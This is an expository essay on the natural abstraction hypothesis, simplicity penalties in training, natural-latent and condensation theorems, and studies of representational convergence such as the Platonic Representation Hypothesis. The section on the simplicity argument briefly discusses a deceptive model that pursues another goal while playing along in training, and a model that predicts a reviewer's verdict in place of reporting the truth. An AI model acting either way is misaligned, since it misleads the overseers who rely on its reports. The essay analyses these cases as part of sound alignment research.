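# The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis and the Case for Simplicity Biases in Training Aligned Models

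## The hypothesis and the argument for simplicity that rests on it

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world has low-dimensional summaries (descriptions that take only a few numbers), and that a wide range of learners, including humans and neural networks, come to use those summaries as their concepts. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, set it out in 2021 as a claim that experiments could eventually test.

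Based on the natural abstraction hypothesis, some alignment researchers hope that training methods that favour simple behaviour will tend to produce models that behave as their developers want. If a trained model already has the concepts that describe what its developers want, behaving that way should take little extra machinery. This argument has several parts, and some could be true while others are false.

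### Models, losses and representations

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A training algorithm produces a trained model by changing the parameters in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones.

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, which requires no labels. In fine-tuning, training continues on a much smaller set of examples of the wanted behaviour, or on people's ratings of the model's outputs. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) argued in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, for alignment, fine-tuning only has to draw out abilities the model already has from pretraining, rather than teach new ones.

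The network computes many intermediate values between input and output, and the pattern of those values for a given input is the network's representation of that input. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) describes a recurring finding that high-level concepts behave approximately like directions. Roughly, some fixed weighted sum of the intermediate values is high when the concept applies and low when it does not. A concept in this form is easy to use, because a later part of the network, or a small module attached to the network, needs only the list of weights.

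### What the hypothesis claims

A litre of air at room temperature contains more than 10²² molecules, and a complete description of it would give the position and velocity of each one. Someone who wants to know how hard the air pushes on a piston needs only its temperature, pressure and volume. The molecules' initial positions and velocities soon become useless for predicting anything at a distance, because each collision magnifies any small uncertainty in them. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the container remain useful because collisions don't change them.

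Wentworth took this as the pattern for concepts in general. For Wentworth, an abstraction summarises the information in one chunk of the world that is relevant "far away". The distance may be physical, conceptual or causal, according to an October 2024 explainer by AISafety.info. The explainer gives the example of a wheel, which would take over 10²⁶ numbers to describe atom by atom, but a handful of facts about its shape and rotation are enough to predict how it acts on everything else.

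The 2021 statement has three sub-claims:

1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself carries the information that matters far away.
2. Human-compatibility: the concepts in people's everyday thought and language are these summaries.
3. Convergence: many different kinds of mind and machine learn roughly the same summaries and use them.

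Wentworth regarded abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical questions, but he hoped to prove much of convergence mathematically. The later theory of natural latents, which precisely defines a good summary, is part of that effort. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review of Wentworth's programme, uses "natural abstraction hypothesis" to refer only to convergence.

Abstractability is a property of the world, so the world could abstract well even if some learners did not converge on its abstractions. In AXRP's podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth separated abstraction, which he takes to be mostly about the structure of the world, from the internal organisation of systems under selection pressure. The claim that a system's internals will come to mirror the abstractions outside it is substantial only if we distinguish the two.

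Wentworth's 2020 essay *Alignment By Default* describes a case in which the mirroring fails. A simulation that tracks every molecule in a forest would predict the forest very well, but nothing in it would correspond simply to "tree", because someone would still have to work out which molecules make up the trees. Real networks can't track every molecule. They must pass information through a limited number of intermediate values, and a summary that keeps only what matters at a distance is an efficient way to use them. Wentworth's evidence was that networks with various architectures and training sets encode "tree" simply, in a single unit or direction.

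Readers of the proposal soon distinguished two versions of it. Under the useful abstraction hypothesis, there is a limited stock of good concepts for describing the world, and a capable model's concepts will probably include the ones people use. The unique abstraction hypothesis is that each part of the world has one natural description, which every learner ends up with. Traditional Pacific navigators sail between two islands by imagining a third and tracking its position against the stars during the voyage. Western anthropologists, who were used to charts drawn from above, had great trouble understanding this method. Sailors can reach the island with either method, which is evidence against the unique abstraction hypothesis but consistent with the useful abstraction hypothesis.

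Wentworth grants that a mind's needs and surroundings affect which abstractions it picks up (people who have never met snow will probably have no concept of it). But he expects the available abstractions to form an approximately discrete set, so that a mind either has the concept of a tree or lacks it, rather than having one of a continuum of similar concepts. AISafety.info is more cautious and allows that a few distinct natural abstractions may correspond to one human concept. If the set is unique, a developer who finds a human-like concept inside a model has found the right one, but if several serviceable versions exist, something in training has to pick out the version people mean.

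### Why training data leave behaviour open

Suppose that a task has 1,024 possible inputs with a yes-or-no answer to each, and that developers train a model on the correct answers to 1,000 of them. The other 24 inputs can be answered in 2²⁴ ways, so 16,777,216 different functions fit the training data perfectly, and only one of them is right on every input. The same arithmetic applies to language models, but with much larger numbers because their possible inputs are practically unlimited. *Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, makes the general point that infinitely many functions can match the training data and differ elsewhere. Inductive bias determines which of these functions the model learns. It consists of the preferences that come from the training algorithm, the architecture, the data and its order, and other design decisions.

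Better theory can state the problem more exactly, but it does not remove it. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) starts from "probably approximately correct" learning, a framework for studying how well a learner can do from a sample of examples, and extends it to cases where developers can check only some of their requirements. Each requirement becomes a proxy with its own loss, distribution of examples and threshold for acceptable performance. The aim is to determine how many proxies a learner must see to do well on the rest. Any such guarantee depends on assumptions that connect the observed requirements with the unobserved ones.

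The intended behaviour is what developers want the model to do, including on inputs where they cannot check it. An unintended behaviour does equally well in training but differs on other inputs. For example, a model that learns to review computer code from human verdicts could fit those verdicts by saying whether the code does what the user asked, or by saying what the human reviewer would conclude. In work on honest question-answering, modules that behave in these two ways are called direct translators and human simulators, respectively. The two behaviours differ when a program is too long and intricate for the reviewer to follow, which is where an automatic review would be most useful.

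With real labels, the intended behaviour may even be at a disadvantage. Where reviewers make mistakes, a model that predicts the reviewer's judgement fits the labels better than one that reports the truth. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, fitting a weaker supervisor's labels should end in perfect imitation, errors included. A November 2025 post with the same main title, *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, argues in Bayesian terms that the strong model can represent the weak one among its hypotheses, so enough evidence should lead it to that hypothesis. The hopeful case in *Alignment By Default* requires data good enough to point towards human values but noisy enough that the learner never learns to model the process that produced the data. Wentworth added that there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions.

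### Adding a penalty

Developers can influence which behaviour training selects by changing the quantity that training minimises. The usual form is

$$\text{total loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}$$

The task loss measures errors on the training examples. The penalty measures a property the developers want to keep small, and λ (lambda) is a positive number that weights the penalty relative to the task loss. The added term is called an auxiliary loss. If it favours some solutions over others, it is also a regulariser.

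Suppose the code-reviewing model can reach a task loss of 0.10 either by reporting whether the code works or by predicting the reviewer. The penalty counts the bits needed to specify the behaviour, say 40 for reporting and 60 for predicting. With λ at zero, the totals are equal, so the loss favours neither behaviour. With λ at 0.001, the totals are 0.14 and 0.16, so the penalty favours the intended behaviour.

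Now let the reviewer's mistakes count, so that predicting the reviewer brings the task loss down to 0.09. Add a lazy third behaviour, approving everything, which takes 5 bits and has a task loss of 0.50. The totals then depend heavily on λ:

| λ | Report whether the code works | Predict the reviewer | Approve everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.5005 |
| 0.001 | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.505 |
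| 0.02 | 0.900 | 1.290 | 0.600 |

Training favours predicting the reviewer when λ is below 0.0005, the value at which the truthful behaviour's 20-bit saving exactly offsets its extra 0.01 of task loss. A large λ favours a behaviour that is simple but useless. These results assume that the truthful behaviour takes 40 bits and predicting the reviewer takes 60. If the bit counts were swapped, the penalty would favour predicting the reviewer at every positive λ.

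An auxiliary loss need not count bits. Burns and colleagues used one that rewards a strong model for confidence in its own answers, even where the labels from a weaker model disagree. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) writes their objective as

$$L = (1-\gamma)\, \mathrm{CE}(f(x), y_w) + \gamma\, \mathrm{CE}(f(x), \hat f(x))$$

Here CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of mismatch between predicted probabilities and an answer. The strong model's output on input x is f(x), the weak label is y_w, and f̂(x) is the answer the strong model currently rates most likely. Dividing by 1 − γ gives the general form with λ = γ/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1. Burns and colleagues describe the purpose as regularisation towards what the pretrained model already knows internally, which is the link with natural abstractions. The term measures confidence,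 so treating it as a measure of simplicity requires a further argument.

Training can also have a simplicity bias, a tendency to select simpler behaviours among those that fit the training data, without an explicit simplicity penalty. This bias may come from the training algorithm and the architecture. Evidence that ordinary training tends to produce simple functions is therefore not evidence that adding a penalty would help. The built-in bias may already provide all the benefit simplicity can offer, or it may favour the wrong behaviour, in which case a penalty of the same kind would make matters worse.

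### From shared concepts to a simplicity penalty

The argument from the hypothesis to a penalty has no canonical statement, so readers have to piece it together from several sources. The closest is Wentworth's *Alignment By Default*, which argues that pretraining probably leaves a model with a simple internal encoding of human values, so later training on data about what people want can succeed by using that encoding. *Convergence of abstractions* similarly suggests that if a world model represents human values accurately enough, a relatively simple optimiser could "point" to that representation as its target. Burns and colleagues cite Wentworth for the idea that natural abstractions are easier to elicit, and they supply a working auxiliary loss. Wentworth's essay relies on the encoding being easy to use and includes no explicit penalty on complexity.

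Put together, the argument has four steps:

1. Different learners converge on shared concepts, so a capable model will have many of the concepts people have.
2. Those shared concepts are enough to express the intended behaviour.
3. For a model that already represents them, the intended behaviour is therefore simpler than the rival behaviours that fit the training data.
4. Some penalty that training can compute tracks this kind of simplicity, so adding it to the loss selects the intended behaviour.

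Wentworth had limited confidence even in his own part of the argument. In 2020 he estimated about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple encoding of human values and, if they did, a 10–20% chance of achieving alignment by this route. He put the chance of the whole path working in the short term at about 10%.

Convergence would not support the rest of the argument if it were a by-product of similar training. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, compares this to sharks and dolphins, which look alike because they evolved under similar pressures. On this view, the similarity between human and machine concepts can be real but disappear when the architecture or the training pressure changes. *An Ontology of Representations* objects that current systems converge on the statistics of the human-scale world as human instruments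 and theories present it, which is much less than one objective set of concepts.

A model could share every human concept of physical objects and still lack a compact concept of what its developers want. According to AISafety.info, a specific conception of value, such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics, is unlikely to be a natural abstraction, although the things people's values are about may well be. If the intended behaviour depends on details of human history or instinct that no general-purpose summary retains, shared concepts will not be enough to express it.

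The claim about simplicity fails if any rival to the intended behaviour fits the data and is simpler. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the relevant measure as roughly "description complexity given a good world model". By that measure, the concepts a model already has make both the intended behaviour and its rivals simpler. The paper argues that human preferences are very complicated to encode, and that even a goal that only refers to them may need many bits to locate them in the world model. A deceptive model, one that pursues some other goal and plays along in training, can instead work out what its overseers want as it goes. *Patterning* (2026) mentions the more mundane possibility that reward models, which score outputs during fine-tuning, favour long answers partly because "longer responses are better" is less complex to implement than a careful judgement of quality.

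Finally, the penalty could fail to favour the intended behaviour even if that behaviour is the simplest in the relevant sense. Developers cannot directly measure how many bits a behaviour takes given the model's own concepts, so they must penalise a stand-in, such as the size of the parameters. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) argues that all behaviours are equally complex until one fixes an "abstraction layer", its general term for whatever interprets a description. If the stand-in implies a different interpreter from the one the model's representations provide, it may rank the behaviours differently, and a larger λ would then only push training harder towards the wrong behaviour.

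## What the theory of natural latents proves

Wentworth's attempt to prove convergence has produced a theorem about translating between two agents' concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about some part of the world but explain it with different latent variables, quantities that neither of them observes directly. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. If it is, anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent could in principle work out hers.

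Two theories can agree on every possible observation and still have entirely different internal structures, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made familiar.

### Mediation and redundancy

Call two observed parts of the world X₁ and X₂. They might be two distant regions of a gas, or two halves of a long series of coin flips. A latent Λ satisfies mediation if it accounts for everything the two parts have in common, so that for someone who knows Λ, seeing X₁ is no further help in predicting X₂:

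$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

It satisfies redundancy if either part is enough to reveal it, which means that there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent. Temperature is roughly a natural latent for two regions of a gas in equilibrium, because a thermometer gives the same reading in either region and the motions of the molecules in the two regions have nothing else in common.

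Mediation alone is easy to achieve. X₁ itself satisfies it, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ from seeing X₁ again. Bob's latent could therefore include irrelevant detail. The theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latents both satisfy mediation and that they agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂. Under these assumptions, Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, for every latent Bob might use, if and only if hers is natural.

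A natural latent is enough to guarantee that Bob's latent determines Alice's. Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Both equal Alice's latent, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary, so Alice's latent is constant once Bob's is fixed. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so the guarantee requires Alice's latent to be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition.

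If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent is a function of the other. Otherwise, the only guarantee is that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, because Bob's may contain information that hers leaves out.

Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only when each variable alone determines some shared quantity and the two are independent given that quantity. Real cases almost always meet these conditions only approximately, so the theorem's usefulness depends on what happens when the conditions fail slightly.

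Wentworth and Lorell measure the failures in bits of entropy, a measure of uncertainty on which a fair coin flip counts as 1 and a known outcome as 0. Let ε_med be the information that X₁ still gives about X₂ once Bob's latent is known, and let ε_red be the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing one part. Then

$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

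where the left side is the uncertainty about Alice's latent for someone who knows Bob's. The redundancy error enters twice because Alice's latent has to be read from each of the two parts. The errors only add up, so conditions that nearly hold give a translation that nearly works.

### A coin observed in two batches

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.2 or 0.8, each equally likely beforehand. X₁ is a batch of 20 flips and X₂ is another. Alice's latent is the coin's bias.

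Mediation holds exactly, because the flips are independent for anyone who knows the bias. Redundancy holds approximately. If a batch contains k heads, the odds in favour of 0.8 over 0.2 are 16^(k−10) to 1, so 13 heads already give odds of 4,096 to 1. Only a nearly even split leaves real doubt:

| Heads in the batch | How often this happens | Uncertainty left about the bias (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 1 |
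| 9 or 11 | 0.8% | 0.32 |
| 8 or 12 | 2.2% | 0.037 |
| 7 or 13 | 5.5% | 0.003 |
| Any other number | 91.3% | less than 0.0003 |

Averaged over all outcomes, the uncertainty after one batch is about 0.0056 bits, down from 1 bit at the start. The bound is therefore 0 + 2 × 0.0056, or about 0.011 bits. Whatever latent Bob uses, if it makes the two batches independent, it determines the bias almost completely.

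With a single flip in each batch, the result is useless. One flip leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the bound is 1.44 bits, which is more than the one bit of uncertainty there was to begin with. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend grouping observations. Their bound gets worse as the number of variables grows, so they treat 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 rather than as 1,000 variables.

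The coin in their example can have any bias between 0 and 1, and no finite batch of flips reveals that bias exactly. A coarser latent, whether heads or tails came up more often in a batch of 1,000 flips, nearly satisfies redundancy. Given a second batch, about 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain about the majority in the first, so the theorem guarantees that the bias determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of 0.5.

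### The earlier results and their critics

Being able to put numbers into the theorem is an advance on Wentworth's earlier mathematics. His telephone theorem, for example, concerns a message passed through a chain of stages. Each stage depends only on the one before it, so information about the start can be lost but never regained. The amount that survives can't fall below zero, so it eventually levels off. Far enough along the chain, neighbouring stages therefore support nearly the same predictions about the start. Wentworth identified abstractions with the information that survives.

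A second approach defined redundant information by resampling. The procedure repeatedly picks one variable from a large set and replaces its value with a random draw that is consistent with all the others. This soon erases information stored in only one variable and leaves the information that many variables share. Wentworth sketched an argument that any information that survives at a distance is a function of the information that survives resampling.

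Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute questioned Wentworth at length about these results and published a review in 2023. He argued that even a superintelligence would need something equivalent to the concept of energy to predict a gas molecule's speed after a long time, unless it simulated the entire gas. Like Wentworth, he hoped that concepts such as "tree" and "window" might work similarly.

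But when Soares tried to apply the resampling theorem to windows, he found that it needed infinitely many variables and implied nothing about any finite number of them, and there are only finitely many windows. Another of Wentworth's results assumes that a small summary captures everything relevant in the data, then derives the form the probabilities must take. Soares objected that the existence of such a summary was what he wanted explained, and Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap.

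Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed the programme in the same year and also objected to the infinite limits. A gear's rotation speed matters to someone a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy, so a theory of what survives at unlimited distance would discard it. Wentworth agreed, and later admitted that the finite case was harder than he expected. The 2025 theorem deals with this objection because it needs only two variables and gives an explicit error.

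The reviewers also pointed out that the telephone theorem doesn't show that the surviving summary is small. A chain that passes on an exact copy of its whole message satisfies the theorem without summarising anything. Wentworth had described the claim about small summaries as basically proven, and he conceded that he had been overexcited. Natural latents need not be small either. If X₁ and X₂ are two copies of one encyclopedia, the full text is a natural latent, and no smaller latent accounts for everything the copies share.

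They also objected that whether information is redundant depends on how the world is divided into variables. Suppose two particles are always close together, either both on the left or both on the right. If the variables are the two positions, each one reveals the side, so the side is redundant. But the system can be described just as well by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Then only the centre of mass reveals the side, so the side is no longer redundant. Wentworth replied that physical locality strongly favours some divisions over others, and that it makes no sense to use variables that mix distant patches of space. One reviewer answered that the centre of mass seems a perfectly reasonable variable. The 2025 theorem does not settle this dispute, because Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob have already agreed on X₁ and X₂.

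The reviewers were also worried that nobody had run a major experiment almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. Wentworth said he ran experiments when they helped him find the right answer, and had done some simple ones on networks that recognise handwritten digits, but was not trying to build a case for outsiders. This is a defensible way to do early research, but it gave people outside the programme little reason to become more confident in the hypothesis.

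### Translatable in principle

Of Chan, Lang and Jenner's objections, the most important for the simplicity argument was that all these results concern how much information a latent contains, not how that information is encoded. They gave the example of a one-way function, which scrambles data in a way that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled version contains all the information in the original but is useless. Wentworth agreed completely and said encoding was the main thing he was working on.

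The 2025 theorem has the same gap. Suppose X₁ and X₂ both contain the product of two primes, each several hundred digits long, along with unrelated noise. Bob's latent is the product and Alice's is the pair of primes. Every such product comes from exactly one pair, so both latents are natural and each is a function of the other. Alice can compute Bob's latent with one multiplication, but Bob would have to factor the product to compute hers. No known method could do that on an ordinary computer in a practical amount of time.

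Bob's program would at least be short, since trying every possible divisor takes a few lines of code. Other translations need a long program. Suppose Alice's latent has 2²⁰ (about a million) possible values, and Bob's has the same values numbered in a random order. For almost any order, specifying which of Bob's numbers matches each of Alice's takes about 19.5 million bits, even though the latent carries only 20 bits of information. The theorem treats this case the same as one where Alice and Bob use the same numbering.

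The case for a simplicity penalty requires that the translation take little extra machinery, but a module that must first unscramble a million values needs a lot. Wentworth and Lorell claim only "translatability in principle", and add that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. Experiments have found that concepts behave approximately like directions, which suggests that real networks may well store them in a convenient form, but the theorem provides no evidence for this.

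The theorem also doesn't establish that a network will store a natural latent at all. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that it should, partly because limited room for intermediate values favours the smallest latent that carries all the shared information. A natural latent is also the largest latent that can be read from every part, which should make it useful to a system that can't rely on any single input. Both arguments are plausible, and experiments on trained networks can test them. Soares, however, thought that a definition loose enough to include everyday concepts such as windows would admit a great many natural abstractions, and that which ones a mind pays attention to would depend heavily on its architecture, training and goals.

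The assumption of identical predictions may also fail in the cases that matter most to alignment. For example, a model that predicts patients' recovery better than any doctor does not share the doctors' probabilities. Alice and Bob can disagree about other things, but the theorem applies only if they agree about X₁ and X₂. A translation between doctor and model would therefore have to start from observations about which both make the same predictions.

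Finally, human concepts may not meet the theorem's conditions. Nobody can tell a dog from a cat by examining one atom, so "dog" is not redundant across the atoms of a dog. The concept comes closer to meeting them across large groups of dogs, because the general features of the species can be estimated from any thousand dogs, and two such groups have little else in common. But "grey dog with three legs" is an equally good candidate for a natural latent over the dogs that fit it. The theorem ensures that such concepts translate, but it doesn't determine which of them a learner with limited capacity will acquire.

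### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) approaches the same problem using code length, so it might seem better suited to connecting shared concepts with simplicity. *Elementary Condensation* (2026) summarises the theory's central claim as roughly that there is a right answer to which concepts some data contains, and that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on it.

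Abram Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) explains the idea with the example of an information desk. Clerks answer visitors' questions from a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Information that helps with several questions should go in a shared notebook, because otherwise a clerk answering those questions together would fetch it more than once.

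*Condensation and Relevance* (2026), Demski's follow-up, describes condensation as sorting information into droplets so that answering a typical question requires only a few of them. Ordinary compression instead aims to make the whole record as short as possible, even if reading any part of it means unpacking everything.

In the coin example, one notebook holds the bias and is tagged with both batches. Each batch's flips go in a separate notebook, written in a code that assumes the reader knows the bias. Recording the bias takes 1 bit, and 20 flips of a coin with known bias take 14.439 bits on average. Answering a question about one batch therefore requires reading 15.439 bits on average, while the theoretical minimum for describing one batch is 15.433. The difference is the redundancy error from before, the 0.0056 bits of uncertainty about the bias that remain after seeing one batch.

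If the first notebook contains batch one in full and the second describes batch two by reference to batch one, the total length is as short as possible. But anyone who asks about batch two alone must fetch both notebooks, a total of about 29.9 bits instead of 15.4.

Eisenstat calls a condensation perfect if the amount of information needed to answer each set of questions equals the theoretical minimum. He proved that when two condensations of the same data are perfect, any latent in one, together with the more general latents above it, is determined by the matching group in the other. A weaker version holds when the amounts are only close to the minimum. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) shows that any approximate natural latent can be turned into an approximate condensation with at most twice the error, and derives the agreement between natural latents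 as a special case of Eisenstat's result. Condensation is more general because it allows a hierarchy in which some latents apply to all the data and others only to part of it.

Perfect condensation is often impossible, even approximately. One example is two fair coin flips and a third variable that records whether they match. Any two of the three are independent, so no two questions share information that could go in a common notebook. But any two determine the third, so separate notebooks use 3 bits for all three questions when 2 should be enough. No other arrangement reaches the minimum for every set of questions.

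Using code length mostly doesn't close the gap between "translatable" and "simple". Code length here is the amount of text a clerk fetches. The clerks follow any instructions perfectly, and the work this takes isn't counted. As Demski acknowledges, condensation "completely ignores computational cost", so a clerk who had to factor an enormous number would get the same score as one who read the answer off the page.

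It is less clear whether the theory limits the length of the instructions. In the desk picture, a notebook with every tag can contain instructions for reading all the others, and its length counts. But Eisenstat's theorem uses entropy, which measures only what is uncertain. A fixed rule for reading the notebooks has zero entropy however long it is, even if it is the table of 19.5 million bits. A version of the agreement theorem that used the lengths of programs could limit how long the translation is, but not how long it takes to run. That limit would still apply only to translating one agent's concepts into another's, whereas the argument for a penalty depends on how many bits a behaviour takes when the model's own representations aren't counted.

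## Whether trained networks converge on the same representations

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does not show whether real networks store the concepts it covers. Researchers can investigate this by giving two trained networks the same inputs and comparing their representations. Most of these experiments measure geometry, meaning which inputs a network represents as similar or different. Two networks with similar geometry may still lack a shared concept, a distinction that both represent in a usable form, such as whether a picture contains an animal. Even if they share a concept, people may not have it. The case for a simplicity penalty depends on the model having human concepts, so findings about geometry support it only as far as they are evidence of shared concepts.

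### Measuring similarity

Researchers compare two networks' representations by comparing the relations among inputs in each. They can't compare the representations number by number, because one network may use 768 values per input and another 4,096. Even in two networks with the same architecture, the values usually play different roles if the networks start from different random parameters. Each input's values are the coordinates of a point, so a network's representation of 1,000 pictures is a cloud of 1,000 points, and researchers check whether two clouds have the same arrangement.

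Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, relied mainly on shared nearest neighbours. For each input, this measure finds the k closest inputs in each network and averages the share that appears in both lists:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

Here n is the number of inputs, and N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the k nearest neighbours of input i in the two networks.

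Suppose that network A represents each of five words by a single number: cat 0, dog 1, horse 3, cart 8 and lorry 10. Network B has cat 0, dog 2, horse 7, cart 8 and lorry 13. With k = 2, the neighbours are:

| Word | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | dog, horse | dog, horse | 2 |
| dog | cat, horse | cat, horse | 2 |
| horse | dog, cat | cart, dog | 1 |
| cart | lorry, horse | horse, lorry | 2 |
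| lorry | cart, horse | cart, horse | 2 |

Nine of the ten places match, so the score is 0.9. Network A groups the horse with the other animals and network B puts it next to the cart, but this difference reduces the number of matches by only one. The measure uses distances only to decide which neighbours are nearest.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes every pair of inputs into account, however far apart they are. It centres each cloud at zero, then calculates the similarity of each pair of inputs by multiplying their values entry by entry and adding the products. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two networks' tables of similarities, treated as lists of numbers. It equals 1 if the tables are proportional, and rotating a cloud or rescaling it evenly doesn't change it. When each input has only one value, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation coefficient, which is about 0.88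 for networks A and B.

Both measures are above zero even for unrelated networks. If A's words were matched with B's at random, the neighbour score would average 0.5 and CKA 0.25.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", Huh and colleagues propose that networks with different training data, objectives and kinds of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and captions are shadows of the same things, and a network that learns enough about either should end up representing the things themselves.

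"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) first compared 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training sets. The models that did well on a standard collection of visual tasks had more similar representations than the models that did badly. The paper then compared how vision models represented pictures from Wikipedia with how language models represented the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the pictures.

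The highest score in the caption experiment was 0.16, which means that a picture and its caption shared between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours on average. Chance would give about 0.01 for 1,024 pairs, so the resemblance is real, but most of the neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a sign of major differences. Information missing from the captions probably explains part of the mismatch, because more detailed captions raised the score.

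Huh and colleagues suggested three causes of convergence. Training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that are good enough for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if there is one. Finally, networks have a built-in simplicity bias, which Huh and colleagues expected to grow with network size. Large networks should therefore settle on similar simple solutions, even though they could fit the data in many complicated ways.

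*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues that task diversity is the main cause of convergence. It also disputes Huh and colleagues' suggestion that energy limits might make the representations of specialised systems diverge, reasoning that such limits could encourage simple features that generalise well.

If simplicity bias causes convergence, it complicates the case for a penalty. That case infers from shared concepts that the intended behaviour is simple, whereas here a preference for simplicity produces the shared concepts. Both could be true, but then convergence would partly be evidence of a bias that training already has.

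Huh and colleagues also proved convergence in an idealised world. They considered a learner that has to distinguish pairs of events that occur close together from pairs chosen at random. With enough data, the similarity it assigns to two events is, up to a constant, the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than they would by chance. If two events occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 4, or about 1.4, ignoring the constant. When every picture and every sentence fully identifies an event, these frequencies are the same in both, so a learner trained on pictures and one trained on sentences reach the same similarities.

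Real pictures and sentences do not fully identify the events they describe. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that "I believe in the freedom of speech" is easy to write down but hard to convey in a picture. The proof therefore gives the least support for convergence on abstract concepts.

All of this evidence concerns geometry, apart from a small study of colour. Distances between colours in language models roughly matched how similar people find the colours, as did distances that Huh and colleagues calculated from how often colours appear near each other in photographs. This is evidence of a human concept, but colour is an easy case because three numbers can describe it.

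### Correcting the measures

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. One reason is width, the number of values a network uses to represent each input. The CKA of two unrelated networks grows roughly in proportion to their width divided by the number of inputs, and in the caption experiment this ratio ranged from 0.19 to 8. By contrast, the chance level for shared neighbours depends only on the number of neighbours and the number of inputs.

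Depth also inflates the scores. Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. Comparing two 12-layer networks gives 144 chances for a high score by luck, and comparing two 48-layer networks gives 2,304.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues randomly reassigned the captions to the pictures many times, repeating the whole search over layers each time. They then rescaled the scores so that the threshold that only about 5% of shuffled runs exceeded became 0 and a perfect score stayed at 1. For example, a real score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20.

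They then repeated the caption experiment on 204 pairs, each with one vision model and one language model. Before the correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models was 0.86. The correction reduced it to 0.45, and the trend also mostly disappeared for other global measures. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85.

Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs they represent as close to one another. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, because Aristotle wrote about relations among things. In EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), Gröger said models may still differ significantly in how they represent the world globally, and that this matters for alignment.

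*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison changed two things at once, because shared neighbours is a local measure that ignores distances, whereas CKA is a global measure that depends on them. The paper therefore introduced a global measure that ignores distances. It found the shortest set of links connecting all the inputs in each network (the minimum spanning tree), then counted the links that both networks' trees contained. All 204 pairs of models agreed more than chance would predict, and agreement generally increased with capability.

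They then gave a shared link less weight the more the two networks disagreed about its length. At one setting, a 10% disagreement reduced a link's weight to about 0.39. That setting left 39% of the local score and 35% of the global score. A setting ten times stricter left less than 6% of either. You and colleagues acknowledged that some drop was inevitable, but the tendency for larger models to agree more also weakened. They concluded that networks converge at both scales on which inputs are related, but much less on how far apart the inputs are.

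Their evidence about the global scale is weaker than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The local and global measures therefore overlap by construction, which may be why they correlated at 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

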